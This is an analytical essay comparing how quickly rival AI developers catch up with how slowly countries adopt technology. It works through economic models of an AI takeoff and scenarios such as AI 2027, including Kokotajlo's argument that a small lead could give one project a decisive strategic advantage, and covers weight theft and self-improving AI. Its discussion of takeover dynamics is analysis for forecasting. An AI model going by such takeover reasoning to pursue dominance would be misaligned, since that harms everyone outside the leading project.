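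The EU fits this description less well than a single state would. It plans three to five shared computing centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, but its members still control most export decisions and run separate electricity grids. A forecast that treats the EU as one developer with 5% of the world's computing power would probably overestimate how quickly it could act.

### When borders matter less

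If the concern is that one company might dominate all the others, the relevant rival is the nearest company, which may be in the same city. In the invented example, the leader is one month ahead, so it may feel strong pressure to cut safety testing short even if its government believes the country has seven months to spare. A forecast of how developers will behave should use the gap between firms unless the government can make them cooperate.

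Open-weight models further weaken the link between a capability and a country. Suppose the best developer in country B, seven months behind the frontier, publishes its model. The slowest developer in country A can download it and move from nine months behind to seven. Someone in country C, which has no developers of its own and previously had no replication lag to measure, can download it too. Anyone able to run the best open-weight model is therefore no further behind the frontier than that model is.

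DeepSeek's spread shows that a Chinese developer's progress can reach users in countries that have no comparable developer. Microsoft estimates DeepSeek's 2025 market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, with two to four times as much use in Africa as in other regions. These figures don't measure how many people downloaded the model, because DeepSeek also offered a free chatbot and the Chinese company Huawei helped to promote it in Africa.

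Country C would still need chips to use a downloaded model widely, so export rules could hold back its use of AI even after it had matched country B's best model.

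## How do economic forecasts of AI use the two lags?

Two economic models from 2026 forecast how an AI takeoff would change the gaps between economies. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) assumes that poorer countries automate their work ten years after the richest ones, a relative adoption lag that stays the same throughout the takeoff. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two gaps between a leading and a following economy, one in technology and one in its use, which close at separate rates. Neither model uses the measured lags between AI developers.

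### The same curve, ten years later

Latham-Proença treats an economy as a long list of tasks, such as driving a truck or filing taxes. A firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine costs less than a person. Machines get cheaper at the same rate everywhere, so firms switch later in countries where machines are expensive or labour is cheap.

Let κ be the difficulty of a task, and let machine costs halve every h years. In country c, t years into the takeoff, a machine does the task at a cost of

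ω(c) × κ × 2^(−t/h).

Here ω(c) covers everything that makes machines costly to run in that country, such as high interest rates, tariffs and unreliable electricity. A person does the task at a cost of u(c), which is the wage divided by the worker's productivity. Firms switch when the two costs are equal, at

t = h log₂(κ × ω(c)/u(c)).

To find the delay D, subtract the switching date in the frontier economy F from the date in the poorer economy P. The difficulty of the task cancels, which leaves

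D = h log₂([ω(P)/u(P)] / [ω(F)/u(F)]).

The ratio inside the logarithm is how many times higher the cost of machines relative to labour is in the poorer economy than at the frontier. If it is ten times higher and machine costs halve every three years, the poorer economy needs 3.32 more halvings, so D is 3 × 3.32, or almost exactly ten years. Because D does not depend on κ, the delay is the same for every task, and the poorer economy's whole automation curve is the frontier's curve shifted ten years later.

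Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), the philanthropic funder's essay accompanying the model, describes a robot that costs $50,000 a year. The worker it replaces costs $65,000 in Seattle and $2,000 in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. The robot already saves money in Seattle, but it would lose $48,000 a year in Lilongwe. If robots cost the same in both cities and halve in price every three years, the 32.5-fold difference in wages means that the robot starts saving money in Lilongwe 15 years later than in Seattle. Wages exaggerate the difference in labour costs, though, because workers in poor countries often get less done with the equipment they have. If the worker in Lilongwe did a third as much work, the difference in labour costs would be about elevenfold and the delay about ten years.

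Poor countries get more of their output from farming and mining, and AI is currently better at office work. This is a reason to expect a delay, but the formula leaves it out. The model also counts China as part of the frontier, so any lag between Chinese and American developers has no effect on its results.

### Where the ten years come from

Latham-Proença has no direct measurement of the cost ratio and bases D mainly on the adoption lags that Comin and Mestieri estimated. The calculation with a tenfold disadvantage and a three-year halving time is only a cross-check, and a weak one, since both inputs are round numbers. A halving time of six years would give a delay of 20 years.

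Comin and Mestieri measure lags from a technology's invention, but D starts when frontier economies adopt it. To measure from frontier adoption instead, Latham-Proença subtracts early adopters' lag from late adopters' lag. The last column below adds the same calculation for the median country.

| Technology | Early adopters (10th percentile) | Median country | Late adopters (90th percentile) | Late minus early | Median minus early |
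|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years | 6 years | 4 years |
| Personal computers | 11 years | 14 years | 17 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| Mobile phones | 11 years | 16 years | 19 years | 8 years | 5 years |

Latham-Proença uses the delay of six to eight years in the fifth column. That figure describes countries with some of the longest delays, but the model applies it to all 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries other than China. The median country was only three to five years behind, but the sample includes rich countries, so the delay for a typical poorer country is probably somewhere between the two columns.

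The remaining years allow for the lower intensity of use in poorer countries. Latham-Proença adds "a few years" for this without a calculation, which could easily be too few. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's usage lags, which combine late arrival with light use much as D is supposed to, can last decades. Coefficient Giving also points out that smartphones, which are fairly cheap, took about 15 years to reach half of Sub-Saharan Africa.

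The two adjustments err in opposite directions, and ten years is a reasonable guess. Latham-Proença also gives substantial weight to 15 and 20 years.

### From ten years to a fivefold income gap

A constant delay can produce a growing income gap if the frontier is speeding up. Coefficient Giving compares this to two cyclists riding thirty seconds apart. When the leader starts downhill, the distance between them grows even though they are still thirty seconds apart.

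In the model, growth speeds up as machines take over more tasks. If machines do a share f of all tasks, output is

(K/f)^f × (N/(1 − f))^(1 − f),

where K is the stock of machines and N the amount of effective labour. While people still do many of the tasks, extra machines add less and less, because there are too few people to do the rest. As f approaches 1 this shortage disappears, and machines can be used to build more machines.

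Latham-Proença assumes that frontier growth rises from 2% to 18% a year over a 15-year takeoff. The 18% comes from Korinek and Suh's scenarios for full automation, in which a dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year. Each equal step in automation between these endpoints raises the sum of growth and 5% depreciation by the same proportion. For example, growth is 7.7% when half of the remaining human tasks are automated. The task model doesn't imply this relationship, and Latham-Proença presents it as a convenient approximation.

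Let b(t) be the amount that AI adds to annual growth. To isolate the effect of the delay, Latham-Proença compares two paths for the same poorer economy. On one path it gets the boost immediately, and its income y₀ grows at g + b(t), where g is its ordinary growth rate. On the other it gets the boost D years later, and its income y(D) grows at g + b(t − D). Subtracting one growth rate from the other and adding up the differences over time gives

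ln(y₀/y(D)) = the integral of b(s) from s = t − D to s = t.

The right-hand side is the last D years of the boost, which the delayed economy has not yet received. Once the boost has been at its full size, B, for D years, the integral is B × D and the income ratio is e^(BD). Growth has risen from 2% to 18%, so B is 0.16, and with D = 10 the ratio is e^1.6, or 4.95.

The income ratio reaches 4.95 in year 25, when the delayed economy completes its own 15-year takeoff. It then stays there indefinitely because both paths grow equally fast.

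| Assumption changed | Final income ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 4.95 |
| Delay of 5 years | 2.2 |
| Delay of 20 years | 24.5 |
| Machines take over 75% of the remaining human tasks | 2.7 |
| Machines take over 50% of the remaining human tasks | 1.8 |
| Growth of 10% under full automation | 2.2 |
| Growth of 30% under full automation | 16.4 |

B and D matter equally because only their product enters the formula. In the central case, the delay costs poorer countries $1.25 quadrillion of income in today's money, more than ten times the world's current annual output. Coefficient Giving values each year of faster adoption at $42.6 trillion.

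A faster takeoff would not necessarily leave poorer countries further behind. If machine costs halved every 18 months instead of every three years, the takeoff and the delay would both be half as long, and the final ratio would fall to 2.2. The calculator published with the model lets users shorten the takeoff to five years while leaving the delay at ten, which raises the estimated welfare loss by almost half. Latham-Proença calls this combination "internally strained" because the same fall in costs drives both the takeoff and the delay.

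Coefficient Giving describes four possible paths after year 25: a plateau in which the fivefold gap stays, a temporary boost after which the gap closes, an ever-growing boost that keeps widening the gap, and a recovery in which poorer countries grow faster than the frontier. The recovery would require growth to come from ideas that anyone can copy rather than from expensive machines, so the essay treats it as a goal rather than a forecast.

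### Would followers complete the curve, or start sooner?

Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the essay, objected that many follower countries never complete the curve. Mali's income per head was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, and much of the world still has incomplete access to electricity. Countries that did catch up usually began by exporting goods made with cheap labour, then invested the earnings in machines. AI could close this route by automating that work.

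Coefficient Giving concedes that a shared endpoint is probably too optimistic, and suggests modelling poorer economies with a lower ceiling on automation or a lower final growth rate. It keeps the shared endpoint for simplicity and because these changes would only strengthen the argument for helping poorer countries catch up.

But with a lower ceiling, the income gap in the model would keep widening instead of settling at a final size. Suppose the poorer economy automated only half of its remaining human tasks. By the model's formula, AI would add 5.7 percentage points to its growth instead of 16, and its income relative to an economy that completed the curve would halve about every seven years. This may be too pessimistic over long periods, because the model's growth rates under partial automation apply only during the takeoff. Still, no value of D can represent an unfinished curve.

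Another objection is that AI's payoffs could shorten the delay. Comin and Mestieri's lags come from technologies such as tractors and telephones, which did not offer adopters 18% growth. Latham-Proença accepts that huge returns would speed adoption where weak incentives are the obstacle. They would speed it less where a country lacks electricity, skilled workers or foreign currency, or where manufacturers sell scarce machines first to the highest bidders in rich countries.

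Latham-Proença also offers a partial defence based on the model. In the model, a firm switches when a machine becomes cheaper than a person, so larger later savings wouldn't change the date. As Latham-Proença acknowledges, this defence depends on the assumption that adoption has no fixed costs. That assumption is hard to accept for changes like the electrification of factories. When there are fixed costs, a larger payoff justifies paying them sooner.

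AI could also remove some obstacles itself, for example by giving a chemical plant in Nigeria engineering advice it can't get locally. Coefficient Giving sees this as a reason for hope, but doubts that it would outweigh the effects of expensive machines and low wages. The direction of the effect seems clear, but neither side has estimated its size.

### Gaps with closing rates

Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, asks when an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can, would keep growing. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. This advantage concerns income and investment, so it doesn't by itself give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

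The model keeps the quality of a country's technology separate from its deployment, which is how widely the economy uses AI. Let Q be the gap in quality between the leader and the follower, Z the gap in deployment, H the gap in computing hardware and G the gap in income. All four are logarithms of ratios, so a gap of zero means equality. The gaps change over time as follows:

dQ/dt = φ + λ₁Q + β min(Z, H)

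dZ/dt = ξ + ρQ + λ₂Z − τ max(Z − H, 0)

dH/dt = ψ + μG + λ₃H.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head starts in quality, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 a year, at full strength for 3 to 24 months |
| λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ | How fast each gap closes (if negative) or grows (if positive) by itself | See below |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology, for example by producing data | 0 to 1 |
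| ρ | How much better technology leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income leads to extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

If hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, the income gap G is Q + Z. A follower could therefore match the leader's technology and still be much poorer because it uses less of that technology.

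Without the other terms, the first equation is dQ/dt = λ₁Q, and the quality gap after t years is Q(0) × e^(λ₁t). The gap's half-life is ln 2/|λ₁|, which for λ₁ = −0.14 is 0.693/0.14, or about five years. Because Q is a logarithm, a leader whose technology is four times as productive would be twice as productive after five years and 1.4 times as productive after ten.

### When a lead feeds itself

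Both gaps can have negative closing rates and the lead can still grow, because wider use improves the technology and better technology encourages wider use. Assume that the head starts have ended and hardware is plentiful. The quality gap shrinks only if βZ is smaller than |λ₁|Q, which means that

Z/Q < |λ₁|/β.

The deployment gap shrinks only if ρQ is smaller than |λ₂|Z, which means that

Z/Q > ρ/|λ₂|.

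Both gaps can shrink together only if the lower limit on Z/Q is below the upper one, so that βρ < λ₁λ₂. If instead

βρ > λ₁λ₂,

at least one gap is always growing, and it eventually pulls the other up with it. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

If a quality gap has a half-life of five years (λ₁ = −0.14) and a deployment gap has a half-life of four years (λ₂ = −0.17), the product λ₁λ₂ is about 0.024.

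| β and ρ | βρ | What happens to the lead in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | Each gap closes at its own rate |
| Both 0.1 | 0.01 | The lead closes, with a half-life of about 13 years |
| Both 0.2 | 0.04 | The lead grows, doubling about every 15 years |

Even weak feedback more than doubles the half-life in this example, so knowing how fast technology spreads is not enough to tell how long a leader stays ahead.

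A shortage of hardware can stop the flywheel, because a leader can't learn from AI systems it has no chips to run. But the leader can spend its extra income on chips. If hardware is scarce and the leader invests quickly, the condition for a growing lead becomes βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ), provided that λ₁ and λ₃ + μ are both negative. One of Sytsma's illustrative cases has closing rates of −0.15 for all three gaps, with β = 0.2, ρ = 0.4 and μ = 0.05. In this case the lead would grow if hardware were plentiful, since 0.08 is more than 0.0225, but it closes when hardware is scarce, since 0.010 is less than 0.015.

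### What the closing rates rest on

| Gap | Range of closing rate | What the range implies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology quality | −0.30 to 0.50 | From a half-life of 2.3 years to a gap that doubles every 1.4 years | Loss of value of research knowledge; estimates of how much automated AI research would speed up progress |
| Deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 | Half-life of 1.9 to 7.7 years | Growth in smartphone ownership |
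| Hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 | Half-life of 1.9 to 6.9 years | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |

Sytsma does not use country-level studies of diffusion to set the range for the technology gap. He cites Comin and Hobijn when reviewing earlier work, but does not base any of the closing rates on their adoption lags. The model is therefore not built on the assumption that a rival developer takes as long to match a technology as a country takes to start using one.

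Sytsma's evidence is only loosely related to what the rates are supposed to measure. For the technology gap, the central estimate, taken from work on patent renewals, is that research knowledge loses about 15% of its value each year. Knowledge can lose value because a rival has caught up, but also because its owner has invented something better. For deployment, Sytsma derives a half-life of about four years from smartphone ownership, which took four years to rise from 10% to 50%. This shows how quickly one population took up a technology, but measuring how quickly a gap between two populations closes would require comparing two such curves.

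The upper end of the technology range represents a leader whose AI improves itself. Recent software progress has been equivalent to doubling the available computing power every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumes that automated research would make this four times as fast, that half of the progress would count towards the quality of technology, and that a quarter of the leader's gain would remain after rivals had copied what they could. The result is

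1.4 × (4 − 1) × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.53,

which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. The last factor, 0.25, is the closest thing in the model to an estimate of how well rival developers keep up, and it is an assumption. Data on frontier replication lags would be useful here.

The model also seems to misuse the 0.5. The calculation gives the rate at which the leader's technology would pull ahead of the follower's, which is a constant addition to Q and belongs in φ. Sytsma uses it as λ₁, which makes Q grow exponentially. If the leader starts with a 65% lead in quality, its lead after five years is 20-fold with the 0.5 in φ and about 440-fold with the 0.5 as λ₁.

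### What the simulations found

Sytsma used the model to simulate 20 years 4,000 times, drawing each uncertain parameter at random from its range. The gaps closed in about a fifth of the runs. The share of runs in which the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower ranged from 39%, with a three-month head start and slow investment, to 62%, with a two-year head start and fast investment. In most of the other runs, the lead was growing but still small, with the leader on average about 30% richer after 20 years.

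Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had a positive λ₁, meaning the leader's technology was improving itself. In nearly all the others, the leader reached that gap by investing its income in hardware. According to Sytsma's shorter essay, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-improving technology and 14.5 years without it.

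These percentages shouldn't be read as probabilities. λ₁ was drawn uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs, and a positive λ₁ always makes the lead grow in this model. The ranges for β and ρ also favor a growing lead. Even if both gaps closed at the fastest rates allowed, λ₁λ₂ would be 0.108, and about 65% of random draws of β and ρ have a larger product. Sytsma says he chose wide ranges for β and ρ because there is no historical evidence for either, but a wide range still favors one result when most of it lies on one side of the threshold.

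The equations are also linear, so catching up never gets easier as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if it did, the gap could level off at a very large size instead of growing without limit.

The comparisons between runs are more informative than the totals. Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower restricts the leader's access to hardware and slows its research once the leader is five times as rich. The strongest intervention prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs where the lead depended on investment, but in only 12% of those with self-improving technology. Acting earlier helped in both groups.

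### Why a lag never closes and a half-life does

A follower that stays ten years behind the leader reaches every level the leader reached, always ten years late. If the gap between them instead has a half-life of five years, it halves every five years, so the follower gradually catches up.

The difference can be seen by taking the fivefold income gap at the end of Latham-Proença's takeoff and giving it a half-life of five years:

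| Years after the takeoff ends for both | Income ratio with a constant ten-year delay | Income ratio with a five-year half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| 5 | 4.95 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 4.95 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 4.95 | 1.1 |

With a constant delay, the gap depends on how fast the leader is growing. If growth at the frontier slowed back to 2%, the follower would catch up after ten years by completing the rest of its own growth boost. With a half-life, the gap shrinks by the same proportion whether the leader is growing by 2% or 18%.

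A gap with a half-life shrinks to zero only if nothing keeps reopening it. If the leader in Sytsma's model had a permanent head start φ in quality, and there were no feedback from deployment, the quality gap would settle at φ/|λ₁|. With φ = 0.14 and λ₁ = −0.14, the leader's technology would stay about 2.7 times as productive as the follower's. A gap that never closes could therefore mean either that rivals aren't catching up or that they are catching up only as fast as the leader moves away.

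The lags between AI developers have looked more like a constant lag behind a moving frontier. Open models were almost five months behind in Dborin's comparison and still about that far behind two years later, so the gap isn't a half-life.

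## Would the replication lag stay at months during a fast takeoff?

Rivals could stay about six months behind the leading AI developer throughout a fast takeoff and still fall further behind in capability. If AI systems do much of the research, six months may bring as much progress as several years did before. Nobody has observed such a takeoff, so forecasters rely on models and scenarios, which differ mainly in how quickly the leader's ideas reach its rivals.

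### Six months at different speeds

Suppose AI speeds up research so that the leader makes as much progress in one month as it used to make in s months. If the leader has kept up this speed for an entire replication lag of m months, it is ahead by what would have taken s × m months at the old pace.

| Speed-up (s) | Gap in ordinary progress if the lag stays at six months | Lag if it shrinks in proportion | Gap in ordinary progress if the lag shrinks |
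|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 18 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 5 years | 18 days | 6 months |

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have recently risen by 14 points a year. Five years of ordinary progress at that pace would add 70 points, more than twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 Pro.

The speed-up would be rising during a takeoff, so the gap is the sum of the leader's progress in each month of the lag. If the leader progressed at 3 times the ordinary rate for three months and 10 times for the next three, it would be 39 months of ordinary progress ahead of a rival six months behind.

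A six-month lag stays fixed if the rival goes through the same acceleration six months later, for example because it needs six more months to build its own AI researchers. The lag shrinks if something speeds up everyone at once, for example if the leader sells its AI researchers to all its competitors on the day it finishes them.

### Could a lead of four months be enough?

In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He started from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster.

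Kokotajlo judged that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. He thought Germany in 1939 would have been a heavy favourite against every country of 1910 combined. If history ran 10 times faster, a 3-year lead would give the same advantage as a 30-year one. At 100 times the speed, a lead of 0.3 years (less than four months) would be enough. Technology companies often have leads of this size.

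The leading project would also have to keep its lead for a few years. Kokotajlo expected leaks to continue at roughly their present rate because they depend on people and institutions. However fast research goes, a spy still needs years to gain an employer's trust. The leading project could therefore hoard its own discoveries while using everything that others published. Britain tried and failed to keep its industrial technology secret, but it had to guard a whole economy for decades. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would become able to dominate at 30% or more.

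Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, withdrew the step in his argument about keeping the lead. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. When everyone finds ideas ten times faster, a leader needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

Suppose a follower gains 45 ideas a year, all from public sources, and the leader has 90 more ideas, which puts it two years ahead. Research then becomes ten times faster. The leader now gains 500 ideas a year and keeps 50 of them secret, while the follower gains the 450 that are public. After two years, the leader is 190 ideas ahead, about twice as many as before, but the follower now needs only five months to gain that many.

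If every project kept all its ideas to itself, the leader's advantage in ideas would grow while its lead in time stayed constant. Coefficient Giving illustrates this with two cyclists, and Kokotajlo with two cars accelerating on a motorway slip road, where the distance between the cars grows but the gap in seconds stays the same. Public ideas act like a strong wind pushing both cars, which shrinks the leader's advantage in seconds.

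Under Kokotajlo's premise, the lead needed for dominance shrinks too. In the example, a tenfold speed-up reduces it from 30 years to three. Before the takeoff, the leader had two of the 30 years it needed. Afterwards, it has five months of the three years it needs, which is proportionally closer but still far short. To close the gap, it would have to produce a large share of the world's progress itself. Kokotajlo suggested that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be doing enough to reach dominance.

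One commenter replied that the mistake changed only the size of the leads, since a gradual takeoff could still end in dominance. Kokotajlo agreed that it could, but thought the corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion whenever many projects shared in the progress. Another commenter pointed out that hoarding gets easier if research speeds up and spying doesn't. Kokotajlo agreed, but wasn't sure this would outweigh the shrinking of the lead.

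A third commenter asked whether dominance depends on a lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo said it might, and that a better model would probably be based on a lead in ideas. This seems right to me only if "ideas" means working capability, because a country with weapons its rival can't counter has an advantage even if the rival would soon have invented them too.

 

Christiano objected that a project which refuses to sell its technology will have less money for chips than its competitors. He found a decisive lead plausible for a major country but not for a company. A company can partly avoid this problem by selling answers from its models while keeping the models secret, as most leading American developers now do. But competitors can then train their own models on those answers, which is called distillation.

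### Catching a leader that has stopped

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning ideas that reach it from the leader. If F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's, the follower's speed is

own research + δ(F − F_B),

where δ is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. Capability runs from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months. The first half takes about 15 months and the second about three.

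Gan assumes that if the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to draw level. Both this figure and the six-month lead follow proposals that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo works with, published in August 2026. Catching up takes longer than the original lead because there is less and less to copy as the gap closes. If the follower's own research has a constant speed a and the gap is G when the leader stops, the catch-up time is

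ln(1 + δG/a)/δ.

If the follower takes twice the length of the lead to catch up, diffusion was supplying about 80% of its progress when the leader stopped. In the full model, where research accelerates, the share is 81% and δ is 10.6% a month.

| Follower | Time to catch a stopped leader |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 12.0 months |
| Half the diffusion, same research of its own | 14.9 months |
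| Half the diffusion, more research of its own to keep its starting speed | 7.6 months |
| No diffusion, same research of its own | About 20 months |
| No diffusion, more research of its own to keep its starting speed | 6.0 months |
| No diffusion, as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 months |

The 20-month figure comes from putting the original follower's research speed into Gan's formula for a follower without diffusion. The other figures are Gan's.

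Stopping leaks therefore helps the leader only if the follower can't replace the lost ideas. If the follower replaces them with its own research, it becomes more dangerous to a leader that pauses, because its progress no longer slows as it catches up. A government whose developers were cut off might well fund more research, so the outcome could fall anywhere between the second and third rows.

If the leader never stops, then in Gan's equations the follower is about five months behind at the end of the 18-month takeoff, only slightly less than at the start. But by then the leader has reached 1 on the capability scale and the follower only about 0.36, so the capability gap has grown about elevenfold, from 0.06 to 0.64.

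The lag is so stable because δ is a rate per calendar month that doesn't rise when research speeds up. A follower with no research of its own would settle 1/δ, or 9.4 months, behind a leader moving at any steady speed. If ideas also leaked ten times faster, the follower would settle less than a month behind. Kokotajlo's corrected argument differs because public ideas in his model reach every project immediately.

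The 81% is calculated from the assumed lead and catch-up time rather than measured, and it is sensitive to both. If the catch-up time were eight months instead of 12, the simple formula would put diffusion's share at about 45%. With a four-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, the share would be 94%. Gan describes the inputs as illustrative, and no leading developer has stopped for long enough to test either assumption.

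Growth in computing power can shorten the replication lag even when neither side is improving its models. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, including during an agreed pause. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. It would need 8.6 months if it resumed a year later and 5.7 months if it resumed after two years, even though the capability gap would be the same on all three dates.

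### The lead in *AI 2027* and later forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In it, the leading American company, OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. This is close to the real gap that year, which Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts at "several months or more".

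By August 2027 DeepCent is only two months behind, but AI has transformed the pace of research. OpenBrain's systems made its algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, 10 times as fast in June 2027 and 25 times as fast by August. Six months at a speed-up of 1.5 is nine months of ordinary algorithmic progress. Two months at 10 to 25 is between 20 and 50 months. The lag has fallen by two thirds while the gap has at least doubled. (Total progress speeds up less, because about half of it normally comes from extra computing power.)

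DeepCent's lag is short largely because of theft. Chinese spies pass on algorithmic secrets for years, and in February 2027 they steal the trained parameters of OpenBrain's Agent-2 model. OpenBrain's American competitors, without such help, are about six months behind: in July they release systems that approach what OpenBrain had in January.

In the scenario, DeepCent's lag should grow after August. The American government has caught the last spy and tightened its chip restrictions. Stolen parameters gave DeepCent a better starting point, but it lacks the chips to keep up, and its AI speeds up research only tenfold. At that rate, DeepCent would need two and a half months to match one month of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress.

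*Why America Wins*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, argues that China will stay three to six months behind the United States through 2028. America has a fivefold advantage in advanced chips, but the essay argues that the lag is short because those chips are spread among many companies. China could put 10% of the world's computing power into one project, compared with 15–20% for the leading American project.

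The assumed lag is also short because knowledge leaks between companies, which learn from each other's papers and products and hire each other's researchers. According to the essay, this is why all the big developers are within about a year of each other. The essay also argues that a larger supply of Chinese researchers probably wouldn't change much, because they would all need chips to test their ideas. In the project's model, a thousandfold increase in top research talent speeds up progress by a factor of only 25.

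The forecast depends on when the takeoff happens. According to the essay, if export controls stay as weak as they were, the American lead will shrink to almost nothing by 2030 as China learns to make its own chips. With strict enforcement, the lead could last until 2035 or beyond. A forecaster who expects a takeoff in the 2030s therefore shouldn't simply reuse the figure of three to six months. In a pair of scenarios for 2028, Anthropic also treats computing power as the most important factor and urges the United States not to make it easier for China to catch up.

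The August 2026 proposals that Gan uses assume a lead of four to eight months, slightly longer than the essay's. Gan also cites forecasts from the AI Futures Model, accessed on 25 October 2026, with medians of 9 to 18 months between automated machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists. A rival four to eight months behind would therefore automate machine-learning engineering before the leader's AI surpassed human scientists, but the rival's AI might still be far less capable than the leader's by then.

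The plan in *AI 2040* (2026), AI Futures Project's newest scenario, would deliberately shorten the replication lag. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and in it the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists "total research transparency" among the plan's four principles. If developers had to publish their methods, rivals could copy them sooner, and a slower takeoff would mean less progress in each month of lag.

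Some readers of *AI 2040* instead wanted legal penalties for sharing advances in AI. One argued that most of the field's progress had depended on researchers sharing their discoveries, including the transformer design behind today's language models. That reader conceded that American secrecy would encourage other governments to invest more in AI research. Kokotajlo worried mainly that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous the systems were.

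### Models that stay inside the company

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research instead of releasing it. A policy like this can lengthen the replication lag because it gives the leader's researchers a better assistant than rivals have and prevents rivals from querying the model to distill it.

The first effect could be large. If an unreleased model triples the leader's research speed while the best public models make its rivals 1.5 times as fast, then in six months the leader makes 18 months of ordinary progress and each rival makes nine. A rival that started six months behind, measured in ordinary progress, is now 15 months behind. Whether the lead keeps reinforcing itself depends on how strongly the feedback outweighs copying, as in Sytsma's model.

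Comparisons of public models might meanwhile show the rivals catching up, because the leader's best public model would be getting older.

Anthropic's recent decisions both protect and reduce its lead. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. This gives rivals less to copy. But Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Both delays give rivals time to catch up. A lag calculated from release dates would measure none of these effects correctly, because it would reflect only the pause in releases.

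A company that withholds its models also gives up revenue, so Christiano's objection applies here too. The objection matters less if investors or a government will pay for the chips, and more in a long takeoff, when competitors have time to reinvest what they earn.

Tighter security also makes research harder for the lab that adopts it. *Why America Wins* suggests that many researchers would quit if their employer moved them to a military base and banned their phones. Secrecy could slow the remaining staff by keeping teams from learning about each other's work. These problems would shrink as AI took over more of the research. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain loses little when it removes employees who lack security clearance, because its AI systems already do most of the work.

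### AI that helps rivals catch up

AI could speed up copying as well as invention. A rival with a capable coding model can have it read the leader's papers, reconstruct the missing details and test many versions at once. It could also study stolen code, which would be of little use in a fast takeoff if human engineers needed a year to understand it. Distillation from public models would also help.

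Each of these methods works best on what the leader has already released or failed to protect. A rival using a six-month-old model to copy today's research has weaker AI help than the leader does. But its task is easier, because it knows the method works and can skip the leader's failed experiments.

Open-weight models narrow the gap between the AI research assistants available to the leader and to its rivals, because any rival with enough chips can use the best of these models for research. A rival that steals a model's weights also narrows the gap, but only for itself. *AI 2027* estimates that the theft of Agent-1, the model before Agent-2, would have made Chinese AI research nearly 50% faster.

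Access to chips limits how quickly a rival can catch up. A rival can copy an idea in an afternoon but still need weeks of computing time to train a model with it. If the leader's research became ten times faster and the rival's training runs still took three months, a six-month lag could not shrink to 18 days, even if every idea leaked immediately. The lag therefore seems unlikely to shrink fully in proportion to the speed-up unless the rival also gets the leader's trained parameters.

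## What goes wrong when one lag is used in place of the other?

A forecaster who assumes rival developers need decades to catch up will wrongly think the leader's position is safe. One who assumes poor countries will benefit from AI within months will expect them to grow rich too soon. Both mistakes are easier to make because "diffusion" has two meanings. In Gan's model it means ideas reaching a rival developer, while economists usually mean a technology spreading among its users. The four arguments below are examples of possible mistakes, not quotations from anyone's work.

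### Decades of adoption, therefore a safe lead

1. Countries have usually started using a new technology decades after its invention.
2. A rival developer needs about as long to match a leader as a country needs to start using a technology. (Faulty step)
3. The leading AI developer will therefore keep its lead for decades.

The first premise is a fair summary of the older technologies in the data. Adoption records provide no evidence for the second, because they don't cover rival producers.

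If a takeoff lasts 18 months and the replication lag is seven months, the nearest rival begins its own takeoff when the leader has 11 months left. A forecaster who used a ten-year adoption lag instead would conclude that the leader finishes eight and a half years before the rival begins.

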